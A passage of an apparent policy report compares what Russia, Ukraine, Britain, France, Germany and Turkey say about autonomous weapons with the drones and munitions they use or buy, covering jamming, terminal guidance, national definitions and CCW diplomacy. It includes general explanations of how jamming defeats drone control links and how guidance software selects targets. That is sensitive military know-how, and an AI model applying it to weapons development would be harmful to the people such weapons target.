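The evidence of autonomy is stronger for the V2U, a newer and cheaper-looking attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence service published a teardown in June 2025 and said that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The service identified a Jetson Orin, a much faster Nvidia computer, on a Chinese circuit board. The drone apparently navigates by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing Western chips in Russian weapons because it wants tighter export controls. But a drone doesn't need such a computer to relay video to a pilot, and installing one in a single-use drone would be an odd expense unless the software used it. Russia has therefore probably used at least one weapon that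 falls within the Geneva characterization. It is not known how often the V2U attacks without an operator or how often it picks the wrong object.

Some earlier claims turned out to be inflated. ZALA had advertised AI target recognition for the KUB, another loitering munition, and when one came down in Kyiv in March 2022, journalists asked whether Russia was using killer robots. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) concluded two months later that Russia had probably not used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. In January 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, said that a ground robot called Marker would automatically recognize and attack American and German tanks. No good evidence emerged that it had. Russian military researchers had admitted in 2018 that operators of the Uran-9, a remotely controlled combat vehicle, kept losing contact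 with it in Syria.

Russian Defense Minister Andrei Belousov announced plans for a separate unmanned forces branch in December 2024, and officers said in November 2025 that it existed. Ukraine had set up its own in 2024. Both branches depend heavily on drones that people fly by hand, so their creation shows how much each army values drones but is little evidence of autonomy.

### How jamming leads to autonomy

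A typical attack drone in this war sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands the same way. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that carries those commands. The commands get through only if the pilot's signal is strong enough relative to the noise when both reach the drone.

Radio power falls with the square of distance. Suppose that the pilot is 10 kilometers from a tank, that the tank carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, and that nothing stands in the way. When the drone is *r* kilometers from the tank, the noise is stronger than the commands by a factor of

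((10 − *r*)/*r*)².

Halfway to the tank, the signal and the noise are equally strong. At one kilometer from the tank, the noise is 81 times as strong as the signal, and at 500 meters it is 361 times as strong. Real links do better if they hop between frequencies or use a relay drone, and worse once the drone dives behind trees and the pilot loses the line of sight. In either case, the pilot tends to lose control just before impact, when steering matters most. At 100 kilometers an hour, the drone covers the last 500 meters in 18 seconds.

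Software can guide the drone through those seconds. In this technique, called terminal guidance, the pilot marks the tank on the screen while the link still works, and the drone's computer then follows that patch of the image and steers toward it. The American Javelin missile has tracked targets selected by its gunner before launch since the 1990s, and cheap drones can now do the same.

The defender can respond by placing more jammers farther forward, so that the pilot loses the link several kilometers out, before the camera can see a tank for the pilot to mark. If the attackers still want to use a radio-controlled drone, it has to navigate on its own, often without satellite navigation because the defender jams that too, and then find a target when it arrives. An army that began by automating the last 18 seconds therefore has a reason to automate the search.

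Russia and Ukraine can counter jamming without autonomy. Since 2024 both armies have flown many drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't affect and which keeps a pilot in control until impact. The cable limits range and can snag or break. Autonomous target recognition is also difficult in this war because both sides use the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone programmed to attack tanks may attack its own side's. But fiber-optic drones still need trained pilots, and the shortage of pilots would push armies toward autonomy even without jamming.

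### Where terminal guidance ends

The table applies the chair's reading of the September 2026 elements to four functions that a drone's software can perform.

| What the software does | Who selects the target | Within the Geneva characterization? |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the drone steady and flies it to a map point | The pilot | No |
| Follows an object that the pilot has marked | The pilot | No |
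| Looks for the object again after losing sight of it | The pilot at first, then possibly the software | Unclear |
| Searches an area for listed types of vehicle | The software | Yes |

The third function is the difficult one. If a marked truck drives behind a barn and two trucks come out, a simple tracker stops tracking or hits whatever is in the middle of the image. A better tracker compares both trucks with its record of the original and picks one. The computer has then selected a target that the pilot may never have seen, although the manufacturer would call this an improvement in terminal guidance.

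On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones launched from trucks parked nearby. It said that some drones lost their signal and continued along planned routes with the help of AI. Whether the drones selected their own targets may depend on the planning, because planners who chose particular parked bombers beforehand would have made the selection themselves. The exception for a "specific group of targets" would arguably cover even software that chose among those bombers, but not a drone told to look for bombers in general.

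A developer may be able to turn a drone that follows a marked truck into one that searches for trucks just by loading new software. A count of drones with terminal guidance is therefore an upper limit on how many could soon select targets, not an estimate of how many already do.

### What Ukraine has said

Russia voted against the General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, and Ukraine abstained. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania also abstained, according to the list published by Human Rights Watch. All five belong to NATO and lie close to Russia. The most likely explanation is that they didn't want to endorse limits on weapons they might need in a war with a country that rejects any limits.

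Since then Ukraine has moved closer to the European mainstream. In November 2025 it joined a European Union working paper that promised full compliance with humanitarian law, a promise almost any government would make, and in February 2026 it signed the A Coruña declaration. In November it was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny.

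With that last position, Ukraine could please its European partners with little risk that a treaty would follow. Everyone in the room expected Russia to object, and under the consensus rule its objection was enough to block one. Ukraine might also sincerely want rules that bind Russia, but its statement in Geneva would be the same either way.

Ukrainian officials have been franker at home. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step" and that Ukraine was doing a lot of research on them. In the same report, Yaroslav Honchar, a lieutenant colonel who helped found the drone group Aerorozvidka, said that military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons. He added, with stress on the last word, "We have not crossed this line yet." Neither man promised that a person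 would always make the decision to kill.

### What Ukraine has bought

The Royal United Services Institute in London estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month by the spring of 2023, many of them to jamming. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that the Ukrainian military had acquired some 10,000 AI-enhanced drones during 2024. That was less than one percent of the well over a million drones it acquired that year.

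Bondar also gave the most widely quoted hit rates, which are 10 to 20 percent for drones that a pilot steers all the way and 70 to 80 percent for those with terminal guidance. At these rates, an army needs five to ten drones per hit without terminal guidance and fewer than one and a half with it, so the guidance would be worth buying even if it tripled the price of the drone. The figures come from the war, not from controlled trials, and may overstate the gain, because units may save the better drones for their best pilots and easier targets, and developers have products to sell. Even if the true gain were half as large, a commander would find it hard to turn down.

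A much bigger order came in July 2025, when Auterion announced a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, at roughly $1,500 each. According to Auterion, the kits let a drone follow a moving target through jamming after an operator has chosen it, so the drone does not select targets itself. European governments have also paid for AI-guided drones for Ukraine.

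In October 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone could recognize 64 types of Russian military equipment. It also said the drone had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. If that is true, someone had crossed Honchar's line within ten months. But the company had a commercial reason to make the claim, and no independent observer confirmed it.

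### Whether the words predict the weapons

The finding for Russia is "words and program agree". Russia told the UN that it would accept no limit on developing or using autonomous weapons, and it has continued to develop them and has probably used them. Anyone who took its 2023 statement literally would have predicted the V2U reasonably well. Russia lost some goodwill by refusing limits, which is a condition of Trager's argument about unwelcome messages, but a country with more goodwill would have lost more.

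Russia's assurances have been a much poorer guide to its conduct than its refusals. Its diplomats say that "good faith and full implementation" of existing law would settle all concerns about autonomous weapons, and that human control helps ensure compliance. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone units around Kherson had committed murder as a crime against humanity. Their pilots could see on video that they were chasing civilians. Because full human control did not protect the victims of those attacks, other governments have little reason to accept Russia's assurances about the law in place of rules on the weapons.

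Ukraine's statements also predict its conduct when they come from Fedorov and Honchar, who correctly forecast more autonomy. Its diplomats' statements in Geneva are much less informative. The evidence is too thin to determine whether Ukrainian forces keep a person in every decision to attack, because the official rule dates from early 2023, the report of a breach relies on a manufacturer's word, and a strike video can't settle the question.

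Land mines are a better test of how Ukraine treats a promise under military pressure. Ukraine was a party to the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel mines, and in November 2023, almost two years into the full-scale war, it still voted for the annual resolution supporting the treaty, according to the UN General Assembly record. Under the treaty, a state that withdraws while it is fighting a war remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for. Russia, which never joined the treaty, had been laying mines across Ukraine throughout the war.

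For years Ukraine kept a binding promise not to use anti-personnel mines, despite the burden, and then stopped when Russia would not accept the same limit. Political pledges about autonomous weapons are weaker than that treaty, and a government under the same pressure could get around them more quietly. Ukraine had to tell the other parties that it was suspending its obligations in order to use mines, but an army can move the human decision from the last seconds of an attack back to the launch with only a software update, and still say that humans are in control.

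## Britain, France and Germany: renouncing "fully autonomous" weapons while buying AI-guided ones

Britain, France and Germany have all renounced "fully autonomous" weapons, a promise that neither Russia nor Ukraine has made. All three are also buying munitions and drones that use AI. Their governments have defined "fully autonomous" so narrowly that no existing weapon is known to qualify. Most people would take the phrase to mean a weapon that can choose and attack a target by itself, and under that definition the purchases could break the promise.

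### Britain's 2017 definition

British ministers have said for years that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft repeated this. It defined an automated system as one that follows preset rules and produces predictable results. It defined an autonomous system as one that is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight.

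A commander who wants to keep tanks from crossing a valley might send a loitering munition to look for them. The munition compares its camera images with stored patterns and dives at a match. It can't understand why the commander wants the tanks stopped, so it can't decide that blocking the road would work better. Under Britain's 2017 definition, the munition is automated rather than autonomous, even if nobody approved the target. Britain acknowledged in the same doctrine that autonomous systems in this sense, which it had renounced, did not exist and might never exist.

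A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that Britain's definition was out of step with those of other governments. Another committee, on AI in weapon systems, reported in December 2023 that Britain had no operational definition, which surprised its members, according to UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, described these members, who were not habitual critics of the armed forces, as drawn entirely from the political and security establishment.

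The committee's definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon is close to what "autonomous weapon" ordinarily means in the Geneva talks, and would include the munition in the valley. The committee defined a "partially" autonomous weapon as one with some decision-making autonomy in functions such as identifying or engaging a target.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) explains why the government refused to adopt either definition. Campaigners tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which the ministry called a threat to British defense interests. The proposed definitions also depended on what a weapon could do, regardless of the controls its users applied. The ministry considered this an unacceptable constraint because a weapon that never acted autonomously in practice might still be banned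 for its "underlying system potential".

This is a reasonable objection to a ban based on capability, but outsiders can inspect a weapon's capabilities more easily than they can watch how soldiers use it. Ministers were also unusually candid in the reply. They evidently expected an ordinary definition to cover weapons that Britain wanted to keep or develop, and admitting this gave their critics an argument. By Trager's reasoning about unwelcome messages, the refusal is therefore more informative than the pledge.

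### Human control without approval of each target

Britain's more recent promise concerns how people control a weapon rather than what type of weapon it is. In its 2024 reply, the government commits to "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout a weapon's life, and opposes creating or using autonomous weapons that would operate in any other way.

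The ministry counts work away from the battlefield as part of this control. Before an attack, people test the weapon, train its operators and write the policy for using it. Afterward, they investigate what happened and update the software.

That commitment does not require a person to approve each target. A British commander could launch a munition over open water, let it find a warship and still claim to have provided context-appropriate human involvement. The commitment rules out careless use more clearly than it rules out any weapon, so it would be hard to show from a contract or a specification that Britain had broken it.

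The ministry also declined the Lords' request that it commit to publishing annual figures for military AI spending. It argued that AI is usually one component of a larger program and that its cost is hard to separate out, as it is for the AI in a smartphone. That is true, but it leaves outsiders with little to compare with the promise. In the April 2024 Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), the defense minister, the Earl of Minto, said that the government agreed with the advice to proceed with caution. Peers were divided, and Computer Weekly reported that some wanted less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

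### What Britain buys

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 made a shift toward autonomy and AI an immediate priority for the conventional forces. It proposed that the army consist of 20 percent crewed vehicles, 40 percent reusable systems such as drones, and 40 percent expendable weapons, including shells, missiles and one-way attack drones. The government planned to spend about £4 billion on autonomous systems during the current Parliament.

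Much of that money has nothing to do with choosing targets. StormShroud, a drone that the Royal Air Force introduced in 2025, jams enemy radars and carries no warhead. In March 2025 Britain announced a deal worth nearly £30 million to supply Ukraine with Altius 600m and 700m loitering munitions, versions of the Anduril drone that can reportedly work without an operator. A pledge about what Britain possesses does not obviously cover weapons it buys for another army.

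The Brimstone missile, a much older British weapon that entered service in 2005, is a better test. Its radar can search an area ahead for armored vehicles and ignore objects that do not match, so an aircrew can fire it without choosing an individual vehicle. In Libya in September 2011, British jets fired a salvo of more than twenty Brimstones at a group of military vehicles. The crews had identified the group, and the missiles selected which vehicle each would hit.

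Brimstone in this mode is probably a fully autonomous weapon under the Lords' definition, but it falls far short of the 2017 definition. Britain owned the missile throughout the years when ministers said the country had no fully autonomous weapons. The Libyan attack might also fit the exception in the Geneva elements for a "specific group of targets", since people had picked the group. But the Geneva category depends on what a weapon can do, and Brimstone can also attack vehicles that its crew has never seen.

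### France: SALA and SALIA

In a speech in April 2019, French Defense Minister Florence Parly said that "Terminator will not parade on July 14", the day of the annual military parade in Paris. She pledged that France would not deploy lethal autonomous weapons, according to SD Québec's *Mission d'information parlementaire sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes (SALA)* (2020). President Emmanuel Macron had already said he was "categorically opposed" to fully autonomous lethal weapons, as quoted in Theatrum Belli's *Dissuader demain de l'emploi d'armes nouvelles*.

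That August, French diplomats told the CCW that they meant weapons that could both define or alter the framework of their own mission without human approval and use lethal force without any human control or supervision. In 2020, two members of the French parliament, Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay, preferred a much broader definition that covered weapons able to choose and engage a target in a changing environment without human intervention. They observed that the great military powers, including France, favored restrictive definitions.

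The most careful version is in the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), an opinion by the defense ministry's ethics committee. The committee used two French acronyms:

- A SALA, or lethal autonomous weapon system, can change its own operating rules beyond the limits set for it, particularly the rules on engaging targets. It can then calculate a decision to act without a commander having assessed the situation.
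- A SALIA, or lethal weapon system integrating autonomy, works within limits that a commander sets after assessing the situation. For a limited time and in a limited area, the commander may assign it tasks that include identifying and engaging targets. It must also have safeguards that prevent commanders from giving up their role.

Suppose a commander orders a munition to destroy artillery inside a five-kilometer square during the next half hour. If the munition finds a gun there and attacks it, it is a SALIA, even though no person saw the gun. It would be a SALA if it found nothing, rewrote its instructions and searched the next valley. The committee's suggested English term for a SALIA, "partially autonomous", can therefore describe a weapon that selects its own target. The committee wanted France to refuse to use, make or export SALAs, but saw military advantages in SALIAs.

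The committee attached real conditions. Only the chain of command could change a SALIA's objectives during a mission, and it had to approve any new limits, however urgent the situation. One SALIA could not give another a mission beyond the original limits, which would restrict drone swarms. Some other safeguards were weaker, such as an emergency off switch only where "appropriate".

One paragraph of the opinion undermines its division between the two types of weapon. The committee could not entirely rule out that a weapon exceeding its instructions might, in exceptional cases, bring a military advantage, and that commanders might find this acceptable. It concluded that keeping the two types separate requires technical or organizational guarantees as well as good behavior. An advisory body had little to gain from raising this possibility, so the passage is a better guide to the temptation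 France may face than Parly's line about Terminator.

The defense ministry responded by condemning any wish to "develop, use or export" fully autonomous weapons, in a statement quoted by ActuIA. This goes further than China's 2018 proposal, which covered only use, but the ministry kept the committee's narrow meaning of "fully". Even specialists can overlook that meaning. *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*, a report from the French business school École de guerre économique, greatly overstates France's promise by describing the SALAs that France rejects as weapons able to select and engage a target without sufficient human intervention.

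### French programs

The French armed forces call loitering munitions "munitions téléopérées", or remotely operated munitions. The name implies that they fall outside the pledge, even if nobody has examined their software. It is probably accurate for the simpler models, which an operator steers by video. In 2024 Defense Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced plans to order about 2,000 loitering munitions, including 100 for Ukraine.

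France is also preparing for more autonomy. A later opinion by the Comité d'éthique de la défense records that the ministry set up a dedicated AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024 to keep the technology under French control. The agency and the army have since announced Pendragon, an experimental combat unit of ground and air robots that they hope to have ready by 2027. Soldiers are supposed to command the unit, which would make its weapons SALIAs at most. None of this contradicts the promise of 2019. The parliamentarians who had proposed the broad definition also urged France to continue its research, because they feared it would otherwise fall behind militarily.

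### Germany's coalition agreements

German parties write their joint program into a coalition agreement before they form a government. Courts do not enforce the agreement, but parties can use it to embarrass each other. The 2013 agreement called for an international ban on fully automated weapons that remove the decision to fire from human control. In 2018 the coalition rejected autonomous weapons "beyond human control" and wanted to outlaw them worldwide.

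The 2021 agreement rejected *lethal* autonomous weapons that are *completely* beyond human control, and each added word narrowed the promise. A weapon that a person launches and could in theory recall is not completely beyond control, even if it selects its target. The parties may only have been copying the language of the Geneva talks, but the new wording left more room for the weapons Germany later bought.

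German diplomats had already gone further in 2018, when they told the Group of Governmental Experts that a weapon must have "the ability to learn and develop self-awareness" to be called autonomous. No army has a self-aware weapon, and engineers don't know how to test for self-awareness. The German condition is at least as hard to meet as any of the five characteristics on China's list.

The defense chapter of Germany's 2025 coalition agreement between the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, by contrast, promises to promote new technologies for the armed forces, including AI and uncrewed systems that can carry weapons. The governing parties announced this direction for procurement before they signed the largest contracts.

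### The German loitering munition contracts

Germany argued for about a decade over arming its remotely piloted drones, and parliament agreed only in 2022. Germany approved the loitering munitions much faster. On 25 February 2026, the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approved contracts with two German start-ups, Helsing for its HX-2 and Stark Defence for its Virtus. AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) described the weapons as the German military's first attack drones.

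The initial orders were worth about €269 million each (DroneXL, 2026). The defense ministry had wanted the option to expand them to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark. The committee instead capped each supplier at €1 billion and told the ministry to report back before it bought more (Defence Industry Europe, *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement*). This cut the combined ceiling from about €4.3 billion to €2 billion.

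AFP reported that the number of drones in the first orders was unspecified. *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), from the German news agency dpa, reports plans for tens of thousands in total. Army Recognition's *Germany Approves €540M Medium-Range Loitering Munition Procurement* (2026) names the German brigade in Lithuania as the priority. A third offer, from the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall for its FV-014, was due before the committee within weeks, and Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives May 2026 as the start of series production.

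The committee's publicly reported conditions concern money and parliamentary control over later orders. Lawmakers warned of "billions in de facto budget commitments", and the Greens objected to the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. There was also an argument about whether the drones worked. The Financial Times had reported in October 2025 that the Virtus missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. IMI (2026), a German antimilitarist research group, complained that this technical dispute had replaced a political debate about a new era in weapons.

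Loitering munitions of this kind fly to an area and automatically propose targets to human operators a safe distance away, according to Defense News' *Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026). This brief public description of human control does not cover what happens when an enemy jams the link and the proposal never reaches the operator.

### One drone under six definitions

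When Helsing announced the HX-2 in December 2024, it said the drone can "search for, re-identify and engage targets" without a signal or a continuous data connection. The company also said a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions.

These phrases could mean that the drone only finds again a tank the operator has already marked, or that it also searches for tanks nobody has marked. "On the loop" does not show which is meant, because it means only that a person watches and can intervene, which is impossible once the radio link is lost.

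The table assumes that an HX-2 can search a defined area for tanks, choose one and attack it after losing contact with its operator. Public evidence does not establish that Germany will use it this way.

| Definition | What the weapon must be able to do | Is the HX-2 covered? |
|---|---|---|
| British doctrine, 2017 | Understand higher-level intent | No |
| German statement, 2018 | Learn and develop self-awareness | No |
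| French position, 2019 | Set or alter its own mission and kill without any human supervision | No |
| French parliamentarians, 2020 | Choose and engage a target alone in a changing environment | Yes |
| House of Lords committee, 2023 | Identify, select and engage targets without further intervention | Yes |
| Geneva elements, 2026, as the chair reads them | Identify, select and engage targets without further intervention | Yes, even if operators always approve the target |

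The three government definitions exclude the drone even on the assumption least favorable to the governments. Germany's purchase therefore does not break its pledge, and Britain and France could buy the same drone without breaking theirs. The two parliaments' definitions would include the drone. Those legislators' countries had the same allies and the same fear of Russia, so military need alone does not explain the governments' narrower wording.

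If the HX-2 can only follow a target that an operator has marked, it falls outside all six definitions, and Germany's purchase is consistent with its pledge.

### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

France and Germany have been among the main advocates of the two-tier approach. In 2022 they, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed it to the Group. Their version would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Other autonomous weapons would be subject to rules including legal reviews, testing, training and limits on where and for how long a weapon operates.

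The French terms fit this two-tier structure closely, since it would ban SALAs and regulate SALIAs. But the ban would cover weapons nobody has, while nearly every weapon that armies are buying would fall under the regulations. A ban on future weapons can still be worthwhile, as with blinding lasers. The value of the approach depends mainly on how strict the regulations are, though, and a government can praise the approach without saying much about what they would require.

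In September 2026, France's delegate told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the elements confirmed the two-tier approach but lacked several points, including a limit on a weapon's ability to modify the parameters of its own mission, according to the United Nations transcript. That ability is the core of the French definition of a SALA, so the agreed text omits the limit that matters most to France's own pledge. France's request for more work on this limit is consistent with what its ministers have promised since 2019.

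Britain moved later than France and Germany, and less far. In September 2025, France and Germany were among the 42 states that declared the draft elements ready for negotiation (United Nations, 2025). *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36, pointed out that Britain was not among them, although it regularly calls the CCW its preferred forum. A year later the British delegate "warmly" welcomed the elements, including a characterization based on capability, an approach Britain had rejected in 2024. The elements were easier to welcome because they have no legal force.

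By the Review Conference of November 2026, all three governments supported negotiating an instrument without fixing its legal status in advance. Two summaries of the same Guardian article describe this position differently. Bot Mutiny counts European and NATO states among those that supported or were open to a new protocol. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations* lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that resisted being bound. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a government may be willing to negotiate but refuse to promise that the result will be legally binding.

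For France and Germany, this was a cautious version of an existing position. According to the United Nations transcript, Panama in September cited a joint paper in which the two countries, with Belgium and Singapore, had even raised the option of calling a negotiating conference by majority vote under Article 8. The change was larger for Britain, which had helped block progress toward regulation in 2021 and still maintained in 2024 that existing law was enough. It also moved Britain somewhat away from the United States, which wanted a non-binding text from the start. But all three, like Ukraine, could expect Russia to object.

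### The governments' case

The three governments can argue that they never promised not to buy AI-guided weapons. They proposed rules for all states and did not offer to disarm first. German troops in Lithuania might have to fight a Russian army that has large numbers of drones and jammers. Defense Minister Boris Pistorius said the German army was drawing on Ukrainian experience. The British ministry said in 2024 that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back responsible states while building unsafe weapons themselves.

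They also argue that a person approves each attack. Germany appears to intend to use its new munitions this way, and such approval would be a strong safeguard if governments guaranteed it. But the British commitment allows other forms of control, and the French ethics committee would let a commander delegate the engagement of targets within set limits. The German coalition agreements reject only weapons beyond human control. Approving every target is therefore closer to a current practice than a promise, and armed forces could stop doing it without withdrawing any pledge.

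France and Germany fit the finding that "a narrow definition leaves the program outside the promise", and both are hedging fairly openly. Their pledges showed that they would like to keep humans in command, but showed almost nothing about which munitions they would buy. Someone who heard Parly speak in 2019 and thought "Terminator" included a drone that chooses which tank to attack would have been misled.

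The same finding applies to Britain's older pledge, because Brimstone and the Altius are far outside the 2017 definition. There is too little evidence to judge whether Britain is keeping its newer promise of meaningful human control. The government has refused to define autonomous weapons and has not said what minimum level of human involvement it would accept.

Outsiders could learn the most from one further disclosure in Germany. The Bundestag has kept the right to hear from the ministry before the next large order, so its members can ask whether an HX-2 that has lost its radio link may attack a target that no operator has marked.

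## Turkey, India and Israel: protecting research, industry and exports

Turkey, India and Israel resist a treaty on autonomous weapons, yet all three joined the consensus on the set of elements in September 2026. Unlike Britain, France and Germany, they have not centered their diplomacy on renouncing "fully autonomous" weapons. Turkey listed what it did not want the elements to affect, including its arms industry. India asked other governments not to stigmatize the technology, and Israel said very little. None of the three joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), whose backers wanted to start negotiating on the draft.

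All three are also outside the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons.

### What Turkey put on the record

On 4 September, shortly before the Group of Governmental Experts adopted its report, the chair explained how he interpreted the paragraph characterizing the weapons and invited comments. Only Turkey asked to speak. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate promised not to discuss that paragraph but then read a statement that addressed it and many other matters.

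Turkey began by accepting the elements on the understanding that they do not prejudge the form of any later instrument and do not create, alter or expand legal obligations. Few delegations would dispute this. Panama, which wants a treaty, also told the preparatory committee that the elements were not binding, although it wanted to keep anyone from using them to weaken existing law.

In the next clause, Turkey named six paragraphs that use the word "must" and said that they only reflect existing duties, which apply to each state according to the treaties it has joined. One of the six concerns legal reviews, which Turkey has no duty to conduct under the First Additional Protocol, so on Turkey's reading that paragraph may require nothing new of it.

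Turkey also denied that its acceptance made the elements evidence of customary law. Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, and lawyers often look for it in texts that many governments have accepted. By calling the elements a "technical reference", Turkey made it harder for a court or a rival to cite the consensus of September 2026 against it later.

Two clauses of Turkey's statement concern the weapons themselves. Minutes after the chair had said that whether the characterization covers a weapon depends on its capability, Turkey called the characterization descriptive and open to later understandings. It also said that the text allows autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including self-protection and navigation. Those two examples are fairly harmless, but the word "including" leaves room for others. If a commander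 sends a munition to search a set area for artillery, the munition is also working within authorized parameters. The French ethics committee would accept such a weapon too, but with more conditions.

On human control, Turkey said that the elements set no standard beyond existing law and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Britain and the United States hold much the same view, but they usually describe the kind of control they favor rather than what they would not accept.

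The delegate then repeated Turkey's position that the Group's work should be neither a step toward a binding instrument nor the basis for one. The last clause protected "legitimate research, development and industrial activities" and ruled out any duty to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The chair's summary of the elements does not suggest such a duty. Turkey was presumably thinking of a later treaty. Inspectors under that treaty might want to see a drone's software, because they could not tell from the outside whether it can select a target.

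### How the maker describes the Kargu

The Turkish weapon closest to these clauses is the Kargu, a four-rotor attack drone that one soldier can carry and launch. STM, a defense company that the EurAsian Times describes as state-owned, makes it. The drone weighs 7.7 kilograms and cruises at 20 meters per second, so it can reach the limit of its 10-kilometer range in just over eight minutes and then circle for about 20 more.

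Early marketing for the KARGU drone presented autonomy as a selling point. The product text in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) promises an "autonomous and precise hit" on vehicles or people and says that a soldier can operate the drone in autonomous or manual mode. The drone was in service with the Turkish armed forces by the time of sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), which still mentions both modes.

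STM's later brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, instead says that an operator carries out the whole strike, in keeping with a "Man-in-the-Loop principle". STM may have changed the software, the rules for using it or only the wording. A company that sells to armies and worries about its reputation would have reason to change the wording whether or not the software or rules had changed.

### What the UN Panel reported from Libya

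The most famous claim about an autonomous weapon came between the earlier and later descriptions. In 2020 Turkey was helping Libya's UN-recognized government fight the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. It identified the attackers as remotely piloted combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

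Many news outlets went further than the Panel, concluding that a robot had hunted people without orders for the first time. The Panel's use of "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary drone made any particular attack. Even a drone programmed to work without a data link may have had one, with an operator using it. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey 'possibly behind world's first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone'* and legal commentators pointed out that the Panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone.

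The evidence behind the passage is also thin. The Panel gave no source for its sentence about the programming, and the annex it cited is an infographic on the Kargu-2. Even the usual date, March 2020, is uncertain. The government's offensive began on 27 March, but the Panel recorded in its table of embargo violations that it identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 on 27 May.

That table does support the Panel's firmer finding, which received much less attention, that Turkey was responsible for sending the Kargu-2 to Libya in violation of the embargo. The Panel was investigating arms transfers, for which it usually had shipping records, photographs or wreckage. It mentioned autonomy only in passing while describing how the war had turned.

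Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the debate should be about whether the drone could tell fighters from civilians and spare people who were wounded or surrendering, rather than whether it killed someone unsupervised. Retreating troops are a hard case because a camera cannot detect an internal injury. An officer who sent out a drone knowing that it could not spare such people might in effect be ordering that nobody be left alive, which is a war crime. But Nasu also argued that the law does not require a person to be involved at the moment of attack, provided that commanders limit where and when the drone operates. If he is right, Turkey's clause on constant control has a respectable legal basis, although that does not solve the problem of sparing the wounded.

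### Two denials

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks by itself. He said an operator has to press a button to attack and can cancel until the drone strikes, according to the EurAsian Times, which cited Nikkei Asia.

İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defense procurement agency, also denied the UN report but conceded, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He added that Turkish forces attack only targets they have identified with complete certainty. No army can meet that standard. He also said that a human controls the flight to the target, whereas STM advertises "fully autonomous navigation".

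Demir's admission is more believable than his assurance, though it also partly served Turkey's interests, because a drone that can do more than Turkey asks of it might appeal to foreign buyers. The admission also affects how the Kargu-2 is classified. If the drone already has software that can select and attack a target, it falls in the Geneva category under the chair's reading, even if an operator has triggered every attack. If Demir meant that engineers could add such software, the classification is less clear, because the chair did not explain whether a capability that needs an update counts.

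### Newer versions and foreign buyers

STM's current product page, *KARGU*, advertises a swarm version whose drones divide into groups, scan an area together, recognize objects, and share out tasks and targets. STM still says that the operator performs the strike. In that arrangement, the software would handle most steps before the attack, and the operator would approve a target that several drones had found and ranked.

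STM is also adding a sensor that finds radio transmitters. According to its newer brochure, *Rotary Wing Loitering Munition System*, the drone can detect any emitting target autonomously and attack it under human control. The listed targets include air defense systems and the controllers of small attack drones. A radar may have nobody near it, but a drone pilot usually holds the controller or sits close to the antenna. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch favor banning autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would have to specify whether a weapon that homes in on a hand-held transmitter counts as targeting equipment or the person holding it.

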